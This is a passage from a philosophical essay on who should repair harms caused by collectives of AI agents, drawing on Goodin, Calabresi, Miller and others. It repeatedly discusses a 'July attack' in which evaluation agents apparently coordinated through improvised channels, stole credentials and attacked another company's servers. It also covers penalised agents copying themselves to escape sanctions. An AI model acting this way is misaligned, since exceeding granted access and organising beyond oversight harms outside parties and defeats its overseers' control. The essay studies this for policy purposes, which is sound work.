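Discussion can also lead a group away from what its members would have concluded alone. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) had several agents discuss uncontroversial moral cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. The group's final judgment was wrong in 19.2% of the cases, which the study attributes to facts that dropped out of the discussion. Yet the majority view in such groups usually matched the answer that the underlying model gave directly, so what looks like a collective view may largely be one model's view repeated. This fits the aggregate reading of the July attack, since nearly all the agents ran on one model.

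### What List proposes for AI systems

List extends his argument about groups to AI. He suggests that a group agent is a kind of AI system, one that runs on people instead of chips. If companies can be fit to be held responsible, software can be too, in principle. In 2021, he thought existing systems fell well short of that.

People are responsible for what an AI system does if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. People at OpenAI designed the research model and authorised the July evaluation, but nobody there knowingly carried out the attack. According to List, such contributions may not always add up to the responsibility we would assign if a person had done the same thing. He compares a system's designer to a parent, who shapes a child but does not normally answer for what the grown child does.

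List proposes settling responsibility before anyone uses the system. Regulators should allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Money or insurance may have to back the arrangement. Developers might make a system fit by programming moral rules into it, which would be easier to check in advance, but nobody knows how to write down morality completely. Training the system on examples of good decisions may capture moral judgment better but is harder to verify. List also discusses a recorder, like the one in an aircraft, that would let investigators reconstruct a system's decisions after an accident. Where no one can make a system fit to be held responsible, he suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for any harm the system does even if they were not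 at fault.

A licensing scheme suits a system that someone plans to deploy. Nobody planned the July collective, so a regulator could not have examined it as a group beforehand. List's scheme could still cover such a case if the legal representative's responsibility extended to whatever the licensed agents did together. OpenAI would then be responsible for the repair whether or not the collective was an agent.

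### Can anything engineered be responsible?

Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, argue that neither groups nor robots are morally responsible. They accept that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', but point out that the members choose the group's purpose and its method of deciding, and that the group acts only through what they knowingly do. They conclude that ultimate responsibility lies with the members.

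That argument does not fully apply to robots, which can act without anyone's continuous control. Hakli and Mäkelä therefore imagine a robot built with every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and emotions. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because of how it acquired its values. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele's story of Beth, an academic who has thought carefully about her life and values many things above work. Her dean secretly hires brainwashers, who replace her values with those of a colleague who works twelve hours a day. Beth now enjoys the long hours and approves of them on reflection, but Mele denies that she is autonomous. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is in a similar position from the start. Even a robot that learns needs an initial objective, such as a reward to maximise, which it seems unable to give up.

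Hakli and Mäkelä answer the objection that genes and upbringing also give people values they never chose. They say that the kind of influence matters, and that engineering resembles brainwashing more than growing up. Collins and de Haan raise a difficulty about companies, which other people also design. They imagine a new mining company whose three departments communicate too slowly. Each department cuts costs, and together the cuts erode the ground until a nearby dam collapses. The company never had a chance to review its own structure, but Collins and de Haan would still hold it responsible, and they propose revising the theory about history to allow this. They limit their argument to well-organised groups that can understand moral reasons, so it would be hard to extend to the July board.

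When the members of a group are AI agents, Hakli and Mäkelä's arguments imply that nobody in the group is responsible. The two argue that responsibility falls on a group's members, and their argument about robots implies that AI members cannot bear it. *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2019) argues that adding people would not solve the problem, because groups of humans and robots cannot be morally responsible either.

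Some philosophers are more optimistic about mixed groups. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox thinks a company with AI staff can still grasp moral matters through its human members, but that it deserves blame for an action only if people played an appropriate role in bringing it about. He would therefore often require AI agents to act, as far as possible, only as members of mixed groups. An all-AI collective fails his test, and a company might too if its AI agents attacked someone and no person there knew.

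### Making an AI system answerable by decision

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes that we stop asking what an AI system really is and treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers to solve practical problems. On this view, the community can confer parts of the bundle separately, so an AI agent might sign contracts and face penalties without having a vote, and without anyone first proving that it is conscious. The agent does need an address, meaning a stable way for others to identify it, communicate with it and make it face consequences.

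Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI agents that have no traceable owner. Such an agent might earn enough to pay for its own servers, keep running for years after its owner dies, and then cause harm. Maritime law had a similar problem with ships, whose owners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, so it let people sue the ship itself. A court can arrest the vessel and, if no owner comes to settle the claim, sell it or its cargo to pay the debt. This doesn't require believing that ships are conscious. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an AI agent's money or halt its software.

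A simpler rule would require every agent to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues expect that rule to fail often, because sponsors can die, disappear or conceal themselves. Even a known owner may argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what the agent did. For agents with known owners, Leibo and colleagues look to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner set aside for a slave to do business on the owner's behalf. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance to cover the damage it might do.

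Agents without owners would have to register to operate in the economy, and a court could cancel the registration. An agent with money and legal standing to lose would have a reason to behave. But a penalised agent might copy itself and return under another name, much as the directors of a failed company can start a new one to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways to prevent this. The first gives each agent a permanent identity. An agent that does harm forfeits a deposit, and other agents refuse to deal with it. The second identifies an agent by its relationships, including those with its creator, its supervisors and its organisation. Penalties can then spread to its supervisors and to any peers that failed to monitor it, and a new copy inherits its creator's reputation.

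The relationship-based approach suits AI collectives better because it gives agents duties to watch one another. Under it, agents that saw the July attack being planned and did nothing might have faced penalties. The board would have been illegal from the start, since agents could operate only within approved relationships.

An address would have helped Hugging Face, because it took a week to trace the agents to OpenAI, and during that week they effectively had no owner. A register would have shortened the delay only if the agents had presented their own credentials, and agents that were stealing other people's credentials might not have done so.

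### Giving tasks to member agents

Computer scientists also use "responsibility" for the tasks of an individual agent. *Prospective Responsibility for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) models responsibilities as shaping an agent's goals, priorities and actions. They can include tasks to complete, properties to maintain and smaller responsibilities to fulfil. An agent in charge of a shared software repository, for example, might have to delete a malicious file, keep other agents from gaining administrator control, and make sure that someone checks the logs each day. Repair and prevention require these kinds of tasks, and an agent can perform them even if it cannot deserve blame.

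*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) gives formal definitions that agents could use to work out in advance what a plan would make them responsible for. An agent bears active responsibility for an outcome if its actions guarantee that outcome, whatever the other agents do and whichever possible starting condition is the real one. If two agents collide, for example, the first is not actively responsible if the second could have waited. Weaker kinds of responsibility apply when an agent allows an outcome without forcing it, and they require only that the outcome was possible from the agent's point of view.

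These definitions would have been of little use in July. No single agent's actions guaranteed an attack on that scale, so an agent trying only to avoid active responsibility for it could still have joined in. Hundreds of agents arguably allowed the attack, but the definitions don't identify which of them should have stopped it. They also assume that agents know exactly how everyone's actions work, but the agents on the board were wrong even about the scorer.

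Assigning tasks also creates a risk. A collective with watchers, vetoes and a way of settling disputes is better at repairing damage, but it is also closer to being a group agent, and it could use the same organisation to attack someone. If OpenAI is right that its models' teamwork carried over from training, any developer who trains agents to divide up remedial work should expect them to divide up other work too.

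### Whether human duties depend on the answer

Someone also has to write these tasks, check that the agents perform them and step in when they don't. The premise that responsibility needs an agent causes little trouble when a person or a company bears the duty. OpenAI can revoke credentials, pay for repairs and monitor its agents. An individualist who objects to assigning duties to a company can assign the work to named staff. Lewis was writing about guilt and Downie about moral faults, and a duty to monitor agents implies neither. List compares a harm that is nobody's fault to a natural disaster, but even he makes an exception for responsibility for "damage prevention and disaster response".

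His comparison between designers and parents suggests a better objection. Parents have to supervise a small child, but they lose most of that duty when the child grows up. If an AI collective became a fully responsible agent, its developers might say that it should now repair any harm it causes. But the collective would have to be a moral agent, which requires more than having its own aims and beliefs. Company law doesn't support the developers either. List points out that treating a company as a legal person does not absolve its directors and managers. *Robot Criminals*, an article on criminal liability, likewise argues that punishing a robot would not absolve its makers, trainers or owners, and might even help to identify the people at fault.

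Until someone shows that a collective can judge right and wrong and act on its judgments, doubts about its agency are a poor reason for its developers to put off remedial work. Those doubts might still affect how the parties divide the burden, if the collective had anything to contribute.

### What a collective needs to discharge a duty

The July agents had nothing of their own to contribute. OpenAI paid even for their computing budgets. If a court had treated the collective like a ship, any money for Hugging Face would still have come from OpenAI. Suing a ship works because the ship is worth something and its owner wants it back. Software that anyone can copy may be worth very little to a creditor.

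A changing membership is less of a problem in itself. The philosopher David Cooper observed that a club or a nation can survive a complete change of members. A club's debts pass from one year's members to the next because it has a name, a bank account and officers. The July collective had no such continuity. If a court had ordered it on 11 July to return what it had taken, nobody could have said with confidence which agents had to obey on 13 July, after so many had stopped running.

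A collective also needs a way to decide who will do what, and to make its members comply, which the July agents could not reliably do. A developer could give a collective a voting procedure. Condorcet's jury theorem states that if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each agent is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time and a majority of eleven about 92%. But *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that language models often make the same mistakes, partly because of shared training. If the eleven agents always made the same mistakes, their vote would be no more reliable than one agent's judgment. This would be especially dangerous if they were voting on whether their own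 repairs had worked.

Leibo and colleagues' proposal is more plausible for long-running agents that remember past interactions, which are their main interest. They describe an AI system that people trust to settle certain disputes and that keeps running after its owner is gone. Such a system has a stable identity and a reputation, and it could hold money. But registrars would still have to verify its identity, and the companies that supply the underlying models would have to refuse service to agents under sanction. Leibo and colleagues assume that the companies already do this. A collective with no money and no lasting identity would require even more of these companies, because someone else would also have to do the repairs.

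## The view that the party best placed to act should act

If an AI collective can't contribute to a repair, somebody else has to do the work. One natural choice is whoever can do it best, however the harm came about. The political philosopher Robert Goodin built a theory of responsibility on a version of this idea in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), arguing that people acquire special responsibilities towards anyone who is especially vulnerable to their choices, including strangers.

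*The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the book, quotes Goodin as saying that the crucial factor in why the duty falls on a particular person is "your special ability to help". In the essay's example, an airline passenger suddenly stops breathing, and the duty to revive him falls more heavily on a doctor, or on a passenger trained in resuscitation, than on a philosopher who doesn't know how.

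### Responsibility for a task

Goodin (2009), in *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare*, imagines a reckless driver who crashes into an innocent one. Both arrive at a small hospital with only one operating theatre, where a police officer tells the physician which driver caused the crash. If their injuries are identical, she might treat the innocent driver first. But if the reckless driver is much worse hurt, Goodin expects most people to want him treated first. Although the reckless driver is to blame for the crash, treating the injured is the physician's responsibility because only she can do it.

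Goodin calls the driver's responsibility "blame-responsibility" and the physician's "task-responsibility", his terms for backward-looking and forward-looking responsibility. Blame can be one reason for giving someone a task, but he thinks public policy should mainly consider who is best able to put things right.

The July attack was similar. Hugging Face was the victim, but it controlled the servers, so it had to lock the agents out. OpenAI was responsible for stopping the agents themselves, and would have been even if nobody there had been at fault.

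In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* (1995), Goodin gives task-responsibility the general form "A ought to see to it that X", where A is an agent and X is a state of affairs. Someone who has to see to it that a dog is fed may feed it, ask a neighbour to do so, or let it find its own food. But A must make sure that some process will bring X about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. It is not enough that the dog happens to have been fed.

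By this standard, OpenAI only partly met its responsibility when it rebuilt the software repository in early July. To ensure that agents could not use the repository to organise, OpenAI would also have had to check what they did afterwards.

In this formula, A bears the duty and has to be an agent, but X need not involve one. X can be that the dog is fed, or it can concern what other agents do, as when a commander must see to it that his troops attack. An overseer could therefore take on responsibility for an AI collective before anyone has decided whether the collective is itself an agent.

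A group can also bear this responsibility. In a 1998 book, Goodin defended the state's responsibility for welfare against the philosopher David Schmidtz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that some responsibilities become collective simply because a coordinated body such as the state can discharge them much more effectively than individuals can. In his chapter on collective responsibility, Goodin denies that "society" is an entity above individuals with a welfare of its own. His argument therefore requires an organisation that can coordinate the work, but not a group mind.

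Blame becomes relevant again when someone neglects a task. Goodin describes a child who dies from her mother's neglect. The neighbours could see the neglect over a long period, while the public health visitor would have made only a brief inspection. He thinks we hold the health visitor more responsible, because checking on children was the visitor's job. Similarly, engineers at another company might have a better view of agents misusing a channel than the channel's monitoring team, but the monitoring team would deserve more blame for missing the misuse.

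### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used economics to reach a related rule. His book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) concerns tort law, which decides who must pay when one party harms another. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on tort theory in fifty years.

Calabresi wanted to replace rules based on fault with rules that place liability on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can avoid a loss at the lowest cost. Suppose cyclists keep hitting an unlit post. The council could paint it white for a few pounds, while hundreds of cyclists would each have to buy a stronger lamp. The council is the cheapest cost avoider, even if some of the cyclists were riding too fast.

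Pardolesi and Tassone's *Guido Calabresi on Torts* describes the three kinds of cost that Calabresi wanted the law to minimise together. Primary costs are injuries plus whatever people spend to avoid them. Secondary costs depend on how the burden is spread, since a loss that would ruin one person may be bearable when thousands share it. Tertiary costs are those of running the system, including lawyers and courts, and they give lawmakers a reason not to make liability for an AI collective depend on whether it is a group agent. The July record supports two rival readings, and experts could argue over them for years at great expense.

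Calabresi's rule assigns liability, whereas Goodin assigns a task. Liability can get the task done indirectly, because a party that will have to pay for a loss has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* presents the rule as requiring the party that can prevent or remedy a problem most cheaply to both do so and pay for it, but the party that acts need not be the one that pays.

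The cheapest cost avoider may be the victim. If Hugging Face could have blocked the attack more cheaply than OpenAI could have prevented it, a strict application of the rule would leave Hugging Face with the loss. Goodin's theory gives more weight to the people at risk. Murakami (2025) observes in *ロバート・グッディンの功利主義的責任論*, a Japanese study of the theory, that readers often consider Goodin's idea of assigning responsibilities in isolation, and connects it back to vulnerability.

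### What being best placed involves

The general idea, which philosophers call the capacity principle, is that remedial responsibilities should go to parties according to their capacity to discharge them. Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, discusses an objection from David Miller, who points out that capacity combines how effectively a party can act with how much acting would burden it. The strongest swimmer on a beach may also be fearful and find it very distressing to rescue a drowning child. If another swimmer is almost as strong and not at all afraid, it isn't obvious that the strongest one should go.

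Ballivian replies that the burden on the rescuer has nothing to do with capacity, and that fear matters only if it makes the rescue more likely to fail. Suppose two swimmers are equally able to save the child, but one is wearing work clothes that the water would ruin and the other is wearing a swimsuit. Ballivian thinks their obligations are equally strong. That seems right if we consider each swimmer alone, since neither could refuse because of her clothes. But if only one of them needs to go in, it makes sense to send the one in the swimsuit. Choosing an overseer for an AI collective also means picking one party from several, so the burden on each candidate should count.

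Effectiveness is not a single ability either. To deal with an AI collective, a party has to know what is happening, have access to the systems involved, have the authority to interfere with them, and act quickly enough. In July no single company had all these advantages:

- **Knowledge.** Hugging Face knew that someone was attacking its servers but not who. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but had not connected them with the attack.
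- **Access.** Modal could shut the agents out of the customer's workspace they had taken over. JFrog could correct the repository software for all of its users.
- **Authority.** OpenAI was entitled to end its own evaluation. The other companies could only defend their systems.
- **Speed.** Hugging Face cut the agents off six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs.
- **Cost.** Replacing a stolen credential is cheap. OpenAI's remedy was more thorough but also more expensive, since it ended with the shutdown of a whole family of models.

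Which party is best placed to act depends on the task. The fastest party may be the right one to stop an attack, but a slower party that knows more about the agents may be better placed to prevent the next one.

Parties can also share some of these advantages with each other. A customer can sign a contract that lets a channel's operator suspend the customer's agents, and a developer can give the operator its own logs. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Goodin argues that we have a general duty to let others do their duty, but no general duty to help them do it. If he is right, a company should not obstruct an operator that has a duty to suspend the company's agents. But handing over logs looks more like help, so a regulator that wants operators to have them would probably need a separate rule.

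### A worked example

Suppose that AI agents from many firms coordinate over a shared channel in a way that harms outsiders. The expected loss is $1,000,000 a year. Three parties could each do something about it: the developer of the model that most of the agents run on, the operator of the channel, and the platform that hosts the agents on its computers. If *L* is the expected loss, *r* is the share of it that a measure prevents and *c* is the yearly cost of the measure, then:

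net saving = *r* × *L* − *c*

| Party | Share of loss prevented | Loss prevented | Cost | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 60% | $600,000 | $600,000 | $0 |
| Channel's operator | 70% | $700,000 | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Hosting platform | 50% | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |

The operator should act, because its measure saves the most after costs. An expected loss of $300,000 would remain. If each of the other measures prevented the same share of this loss as of the original one, the developer's would prevent $180,000 at a cost of $600,000, and the platform's would prevent $150,000 at a cost of $400,000. Neither would be worth adding even if it prevented the entire remaining loss, because each costs more than $300,000.

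Only one party needs to act at these stakes, but more may need to act when the stakes are higher. If the expected loss were $5,000,000, the operator's measure would still be the best one to start with, and it would reduce the loss to $1,500,000. The platform could then prevent another $750,000 for $400,000, so it should act as well. The developer's measure would still not be worth its cost, because it would prevent only $450,000 of the remaining $750,000 and cost $600,000. If the expected loss were below about $143,000, even the operator's measure would cost more than it saved.

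A disagreement about cost could also change who should act. Suppose the agents had improvised the channel themselves, as they did in July, so it had no operator. If effectiveness alone is the test, as Ballivian proposes, the developer would be better placed than the platform, because it can prevent 60% of the loss rather than 50%. If the test is net saving, the platform should act, because the developer's measure would cost the developer as much as it saved outsiders.

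In practice these figures would be rough estimates. An expected loss of $1,000,000 a year might mean a 1% chance of losing $100,000,000, and nobody can measure such a chance precisely. But Goodin points out that to assign a task, we usually need to know only that it is more one party's job than another's, not how much more. Even if the operator's measure cost five times the estimate, its net saving would still be $200,000, twice the platform's.

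The calculation uses only the size of the loss and the effect and cost of each measure, so it does not depend on whether the collective is a group agent. The result would be the same if a software fault had caused the harm. The estimates might be harder to separate from questions about agency, because the operator's 70% figure holds only if the agents do not move to another channel.

### Who acts and who pays

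The operator in this example might complain that it has to make up for other companies' carelessness. Schmidtz had a related worry about welfare. According to a 1999 review in Reason magazine, he objected to "externalized" responsibility, which roughly means leaving others to deal with the consequences of one's choices, rather than to collective responsibility itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as inferring who should remedy a problem directly from who caused it.

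Someone who agrees with Goodin can reply that the party that does the work need not pay for it. The physician has to operate on the reckless driver but doesn't have to cover the bill. In the same way, the operator could carry out its measure and charge the firms whose agents use the channel. If there were twenty firms, each would pay $5,000 under an equal split. The net saving would still be $600,000, since the charge only moves money between parties.

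Dividing the bill by fault would bring back the problem of tracing what each agent contributed. Goodin points to workers' compensation, where lawmakers faced a similar problem. Claims based on fault often left injured workers with nothing, so governments set up compulsory insurance that pays for an injury without an inquiry into who caused it. The firms on the channel could pay into a similar fund, which would also compensate victims for the $300,000 in losses that the operator's measure does not prevent.

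A flat charge, however, gives firms less reason to be careful, because careful and careless firms pay the same. Goodin wants strong evidence that a penalty will change people's behaviour before it is imposed, but he has in mind people in poverty and injured drivers, who may be unable to plan ahead or may suffer badly if they are refused help. Companies routinely plan ahead and compare costs, and a higher bill does them far less harm than delayed surgery does to an injured man. A charge that rises when a firm's agents cause trouble is therefore easier to defend. It would again require some inquiry into who did what, but the operator could act before the inquiry was finished. Whether a firm's other links to the harm should affect its share is a further question of fairness.

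Charging the firms does not fully prevent capable parties from being overburdened. A large hosting platform might be best placed to do one task after another because it has skilled staff and good tools. Remedial projects compete for limited resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article points out, so nobody can sensibly assign each one in isolation. A platform that could do any one of ten tasks well might do them badly if it took on all ten, so whoever assigns a new task should consider what the platform is already doing.

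### Parties that avoid capacity or lose it

If responsibility follows capacity, a company may prefer not to acquire it. An operator that keeps no logs cannot detect harmful coordination, so it can claim that someone else is better placed to act. The usual answer is to impose a duty to acquire the capacity. If logging cost the operator $150,000 to set up, its net saving in the first year would fall to $450,000. That is still much more than the platform's, so the operator should set up the logs. A regulator should compare what the parties could do after a reasonable investment, not just what they can do today.

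OpenAI could not have used lack of capacity as an excuse in July, because it already had monitors it could have applied. A small channel run by volunteers would have a better excuse. If it had no money for monitoring, a duty to build a monitoring system might force the channel to close, and the loss to its users should count too.

Capacity also changes with technology. Goodin notes that when someone must take a particular step only because it is the sole way to bring about a result, they no longer have to take it if another way appears. If the hosting platform developed a tool that prevented 80% of the loss for $50,000 a year, its net saving would be $750,000, compared with the operator's $600,000. Moving the task to the platform would then save an extra $150,000 a year, minus the cost of the handover.

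If regulators reassigned the task whenever a slightly better candidate appeared, nobody would have much reason to invest in doing it well. They could instead review the assignment only on fixed dates, unless a serious incident justified an earlier review. The right interval is hard to choose because new models can appear within months and change what agents can do, while an operator may need most of a year to build a monitoring system and train people to use it.

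### When each party waits for another

Goodin imagines a swimmer drowning equally far from two lifeguards. Either could save him, but neither moves. Goodin would hold each lifeguard fully rather than half to blame, but blaming them would not save the swimmer. Several companies could end up in the lifeguards' position if they had roughly the same ability to stop an AI collective and each expected another to act.

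Unclear responsibilities also make it harder to blame anyone afterwards. In another of Goodin's cases, a security guard fails to search a corridor where terrorists have hidden a bomb. The guard has a much better excuse if he had good reason to think someone else was supposed to search it. A vague rule that "whoever is best placed" should stop harmful agents could therefore leave victims unprotected and give every company an excuse.

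The remedy is to name one party in advance. *Parental Responsibility*, an essay that draws on Goodin's 1985 book, quotes him as saying that somebody must have special responsibility for looking after a child, but that who it is will be "a matter for social determination". If the operator and the platform are almost equally well placed to stop a collective, having a regulator choose one matters more than which one it picks. Goodin adds that some tasks go well only if one party acts and the others stay out of the way. If two companies started shutting down agents and restarting servers at the same time, one might destroy evidence that the other needed.

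The named party may still fail, so it needs a backup. Goodin compares the backup to godparents, who step in if a child's parents do not do their job. But having a backup can tempt the first party to neglect its task. Goodin describes a firm that makes a quick profit from a process it knows will cause lasting harm, then declares bankruptcy because it expects the government to clean up. If the government fails to do so, he holds the firm fully responsible for the harm and the government partly responsible.

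A rule for the shared channel could guard against this by giving the operator, for example, 30 minutes after a serious alert to suspend the agents. After that, the hosting platform would cut them off and bill the operator. The platform would have to receive the alert at the same time as the operator, and its contracts would have to let it cut off the agents without asking each customer first.

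## The view that several links to a harm create the duty

Suppose a developer and a hosting platform could stop a harmful AI collective equally well and at the same cost, but the developer trained the agents and the platform only rented out the computers. A rule based on capacity alone gives no reason to choose between them, yet most people would turn to the developer first. David Miller's connection theory can explain why. It describes six links between a party and a bad situation, including capacity, and each can give the party a reason to put the situation right. Miller first set out the theory in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and returned to it in his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), where he asks which nations should relieve severe deprivation in others.

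Miller begins with the people who need help, not with those who may have harmed them. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, quotes him as calling it "morally intolerable" to let suffering continue when someone could remedy it, so Miller concludes that we must hold some person or group responsible for relieving it. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, contrasts this with "reparatory" reasoning, in which we first identify who contributed to a harmful process or gained from it, then hold them responsible in proportion. With an AI collective, Miller's approach lets us start with the damage and look for someone to deal with it, without first tracing each party's contribution as reparatory reasoning requires.

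Miller's premise fits some AI harms better than others. According to Iwaki, Miller considers a situation of global poverty unacceptable when it fails to meet basic human rights, such as those to food, health care and physical security. A collective that shut down a hospital's computers would plainly create an unacceptable situation by this standard. The theft of credentials and four private code repositories is much less serious, and anyone who applies the theory to it has to add that ordinary losses also call for a remedy. Miller's example of the polluted river suggests that he would agree.

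### Six links and how they combine

Collins illustrates the theory with a mountaineering team. One climber has hurt himself and needs help to get down, and any of six links might connect a particular teammate to him.

Causal, outcome and moral responsibility mean the same here as in the bonfire example. The teammate has the causal link if she dislodged a stone she could not have seen, the outcome link if he fell on a steep route she had picked with proper care, and the moral link if she picked it despite a clear warning. The benefit link applies if she gains from his injury, for example by taking over his paid work as a guide. The capacity link applies if she is especially able to help him, and the community link applies if they share a tie such as friendship, family or nationality.

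For outcome responsibility, Miller asks what a reasonable person would have foreseen, whether or not the person in question foresaw it (2007 book, quoted in Dzah 2017, *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice*). The polluter in the river example could not have foreseen the damage, so by this test his duty would have to rest on another link, such as causation or the money he saved by dumping the waste.

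A link to a harm gives someone a reason to act, but not always a duty. Dzah gives the example of a supplier who loses customers because a rival across the street sells better goods. The rival is outcome responsible for the loss but owes no compensation.

The most important link varies from case to case. If the climber's injury is serious, Collins thinks the strongest teammate should perhaps go with him, in case he needs carrying. If the injury is slight, his closest friend may be a better choice. Links also add up, so a sister who caused the accident and is an excellent mountaineer has three reasons to go. A reason counts for less if the link is weak, for instance if the two have been estranged for years. Collins also suggests that we may be able to ask for a greater sacrifice from someone who is to blame than from someone who merely happens to be able to help.

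When the links point to different parties, Miller writes that "there is no algorithm" for choosing between them (quoted in Brooks, *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*). In his view, we have to rely on our intuitions about which links matter more.

### If the collective is not an agent

In Collins's account, each link connects a moral agent, who may owe something, to whoever is in the bad situation. If we ask what a company owes the victims of an AI collective, the link is between the company and the victims. The collective does not have to be at either end, so most of the links do not depend on whether it is an agent.

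The capacity link does not require AI agents to form a group agent, because a company can suspend its agents whether or not they form one. The benefit link does not require this either. If AI agents that sell one shop's goods flood a rival's website and drive away the rival's customers, the shop gains whether a group agent planned this or the agents all happened to visit at once. Merely causing a harm requires no agent at all, since a gust of wind can do it, and a company that released the agents helped to cause what followed.

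Community also remains as a link, because it is a relationship between the company and the victims, but it will often be weak. Miller is mainly interested in the ties between members of a nation. Brooks finds three tests in Miller's work for when such a tie carries extra moral weight: the relationship must be valuable in itself, special duties must be integral to it, and honouring those duties must not give outsiders less than they deserve. Brooks argues that ties between members of a church can pass these tests, and he suggests that ties between members of a profession might. If so, security engineers at rival AI companies could owe one another help after an attack. The tie between a company and its customer would probably fail the first test, because each values the relationship for what they gain from it, though their contract may create separate duties.

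Outcome and moral responsibility both require an agent. Dzah notes that outcome responsibility presupposes agency, though not necessarily intention. If an AI collective is only a crowd and not an agent, it can't be linked to the harm in either of these ways, though the people and firms around it can be.

The strength of those two links may still depend on what the collective is. If a group agent decided on an attack, its developer could argue that the decision was the group's own, much as List says that parents do not normally answer for what their grown children do. If the agents were a crowd reacting in similar ways to the same impossible tasks, the attack looks more like a direct result of how the developer set up the test. But pointing to the group's decision gives the developer only a limited defence, because staff who have watched agents organise can foresee, without a theory of group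 agency, that agents may organise again.

### Three companies in the July attack

OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents organised through repository software made by JFrog. The table gives a rough judgment, based on the published facts, of how each company is linked to the damage and to the risk of a repeat.

| Link | OpenAI (developer) | Hugging Face (attacked host) | JFrog (supplier of shared infrastructure) |
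|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Strong: it trained most of the agents' model and ran the tests | Weak: agents found a way into its servers | Some: agents organised through its software |
| Outcome | Strong: it resumed the tests after staff had seen agents using a message board | None | Doubtful: few suppliers would have foreseen this use |
| Moral | Arguable: it concedes that it should have acted sooner on some signals | None shown | None shown |
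| Benefit | Slight: it learned how to improve its monitoring | None | Slight: it learned of a flaw in its software |
| Capacity | Strong for stopping and retraining the agents | Strong for securing its own servers | Strong for correcting the software for all users |
| Community | Some: it is a customer in the same field | Strong towards the people who use its platform | Weak |

All three companies are well able to do some part of the work, so we can use capacity to assign tasks but not to decide who should carry most of the burden. The other links point clearly to OpenAI. Hugging Face had to secure its own servers, but that doesn't mean it should bear the cost. A supporter of Miller's theory could ask OpenAI to pay for Hugging Face's response without first deciding whether anyone at OpenAI deserves blame.

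The benefit link is harder to judge than it appears in the table. Collins defines it as gaining from the victim's bad situation, and OpenAI gained little from the attack itself. But OpenAI presumably gains from testing its models, and the attack grew out of a test. Iwaki cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who thinks developed nations owe something for environmental damage because they profited from the activity that caused it. If benefit includes gains from the activity that led to the harm, OpenAI's link is much stronger, and JFrog has one too, because it sells the software.

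### Brooks's criticism and the lack of a ranking

The July attack is a fairly easy case because OpenAI is both closely linked to the harm and rich enough to repair it. Brooks (2002), in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that in other cases Miller's theory allows the culpable to escape, because a state may be to blame for suffering it caused elsewhere yet not be the one that has to remedy it. Brooks also complains that no international mechanism ensures that the responsible state will help or that the culpable one will answer for what it did.

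His objection also applies to AI. Suppose a small start-up knowingly releases agents without safeguards, and the agents damage files belonging to a large hosting platform's customers. The start-up caused the damage and is to blame for it, but the platform has a relationship with the victims and is far more able to repair the damage. Since Miller does not rank the links, someone could reasonably assign the whole repair to the platform and ask nothing of the start-up.

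Miller's defenders can answer that the start-up still deserves blame even if the platform repairs the harm, and that the platform could bill the start-up for the repair. This is a good answer if a court can make the start-up pay. But if the start-up is in a country whose courts won't hear the case, the platform bears the whole cost of the start-up's recklessness. Brooks's complaint about the missing mechanism is then at least as serious as his complaint about the theory.

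The lack of a ranking causes trouble even when nobody is trying to escape the duty. Two impartial judges could agree on every fact about the start-up and the platform and still choose differently, and each company could defend whichever weighting suited it. The links are also hard to measure. Iwaki describes a "disentanglement problem" in which many parties contribute to a harm through a complex system, and it is next to impossible to say how much each one contributed or gained. The problem was manageable in July because a single company ran the agents, but it would have been much worse if twenty companies' agents had met on an open channel.

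Several writers have tried to give the theory more structure. Brooks later proposed a two-tier procedure. Dzah gives priority to capacity and treats it as a threshold, so if a wrongdoing state cannot provide the remedy, the duty passes to a group of states that can. This keeps the duty from ending up with a party that cannot help. But it makes Brooks's first objection harder to answer, because a start-up that has spent all its money would be excluded at the first step.

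Giving priority to capacity also does not settle which of several capable parties should act first. In *Ranking Agents of Justice*, Williams asks when a corporation should step in if a state has failed to act, and finds that capacity alone is too simple a test.

Others accept several grounds for a duty and do not rank them. The philosopher Tracy Isaacs treats causal involvement as adding weight to a duty to remedy a harm, not as a condition for having one. Marion Smiley is also a pluralist about these grounds. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on collective responsibility considers causation, capacity and fairness as possible reasons for assigning forward-looking responsibility. For an AI collective, a pluralist can say that a developer whose agents played a minor part has a somewhat stronger duty than a bystander, without proving that its agents made the difference. This position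 is sensible, but a regulator facing two unwilling companies would still need a way to decide between them.

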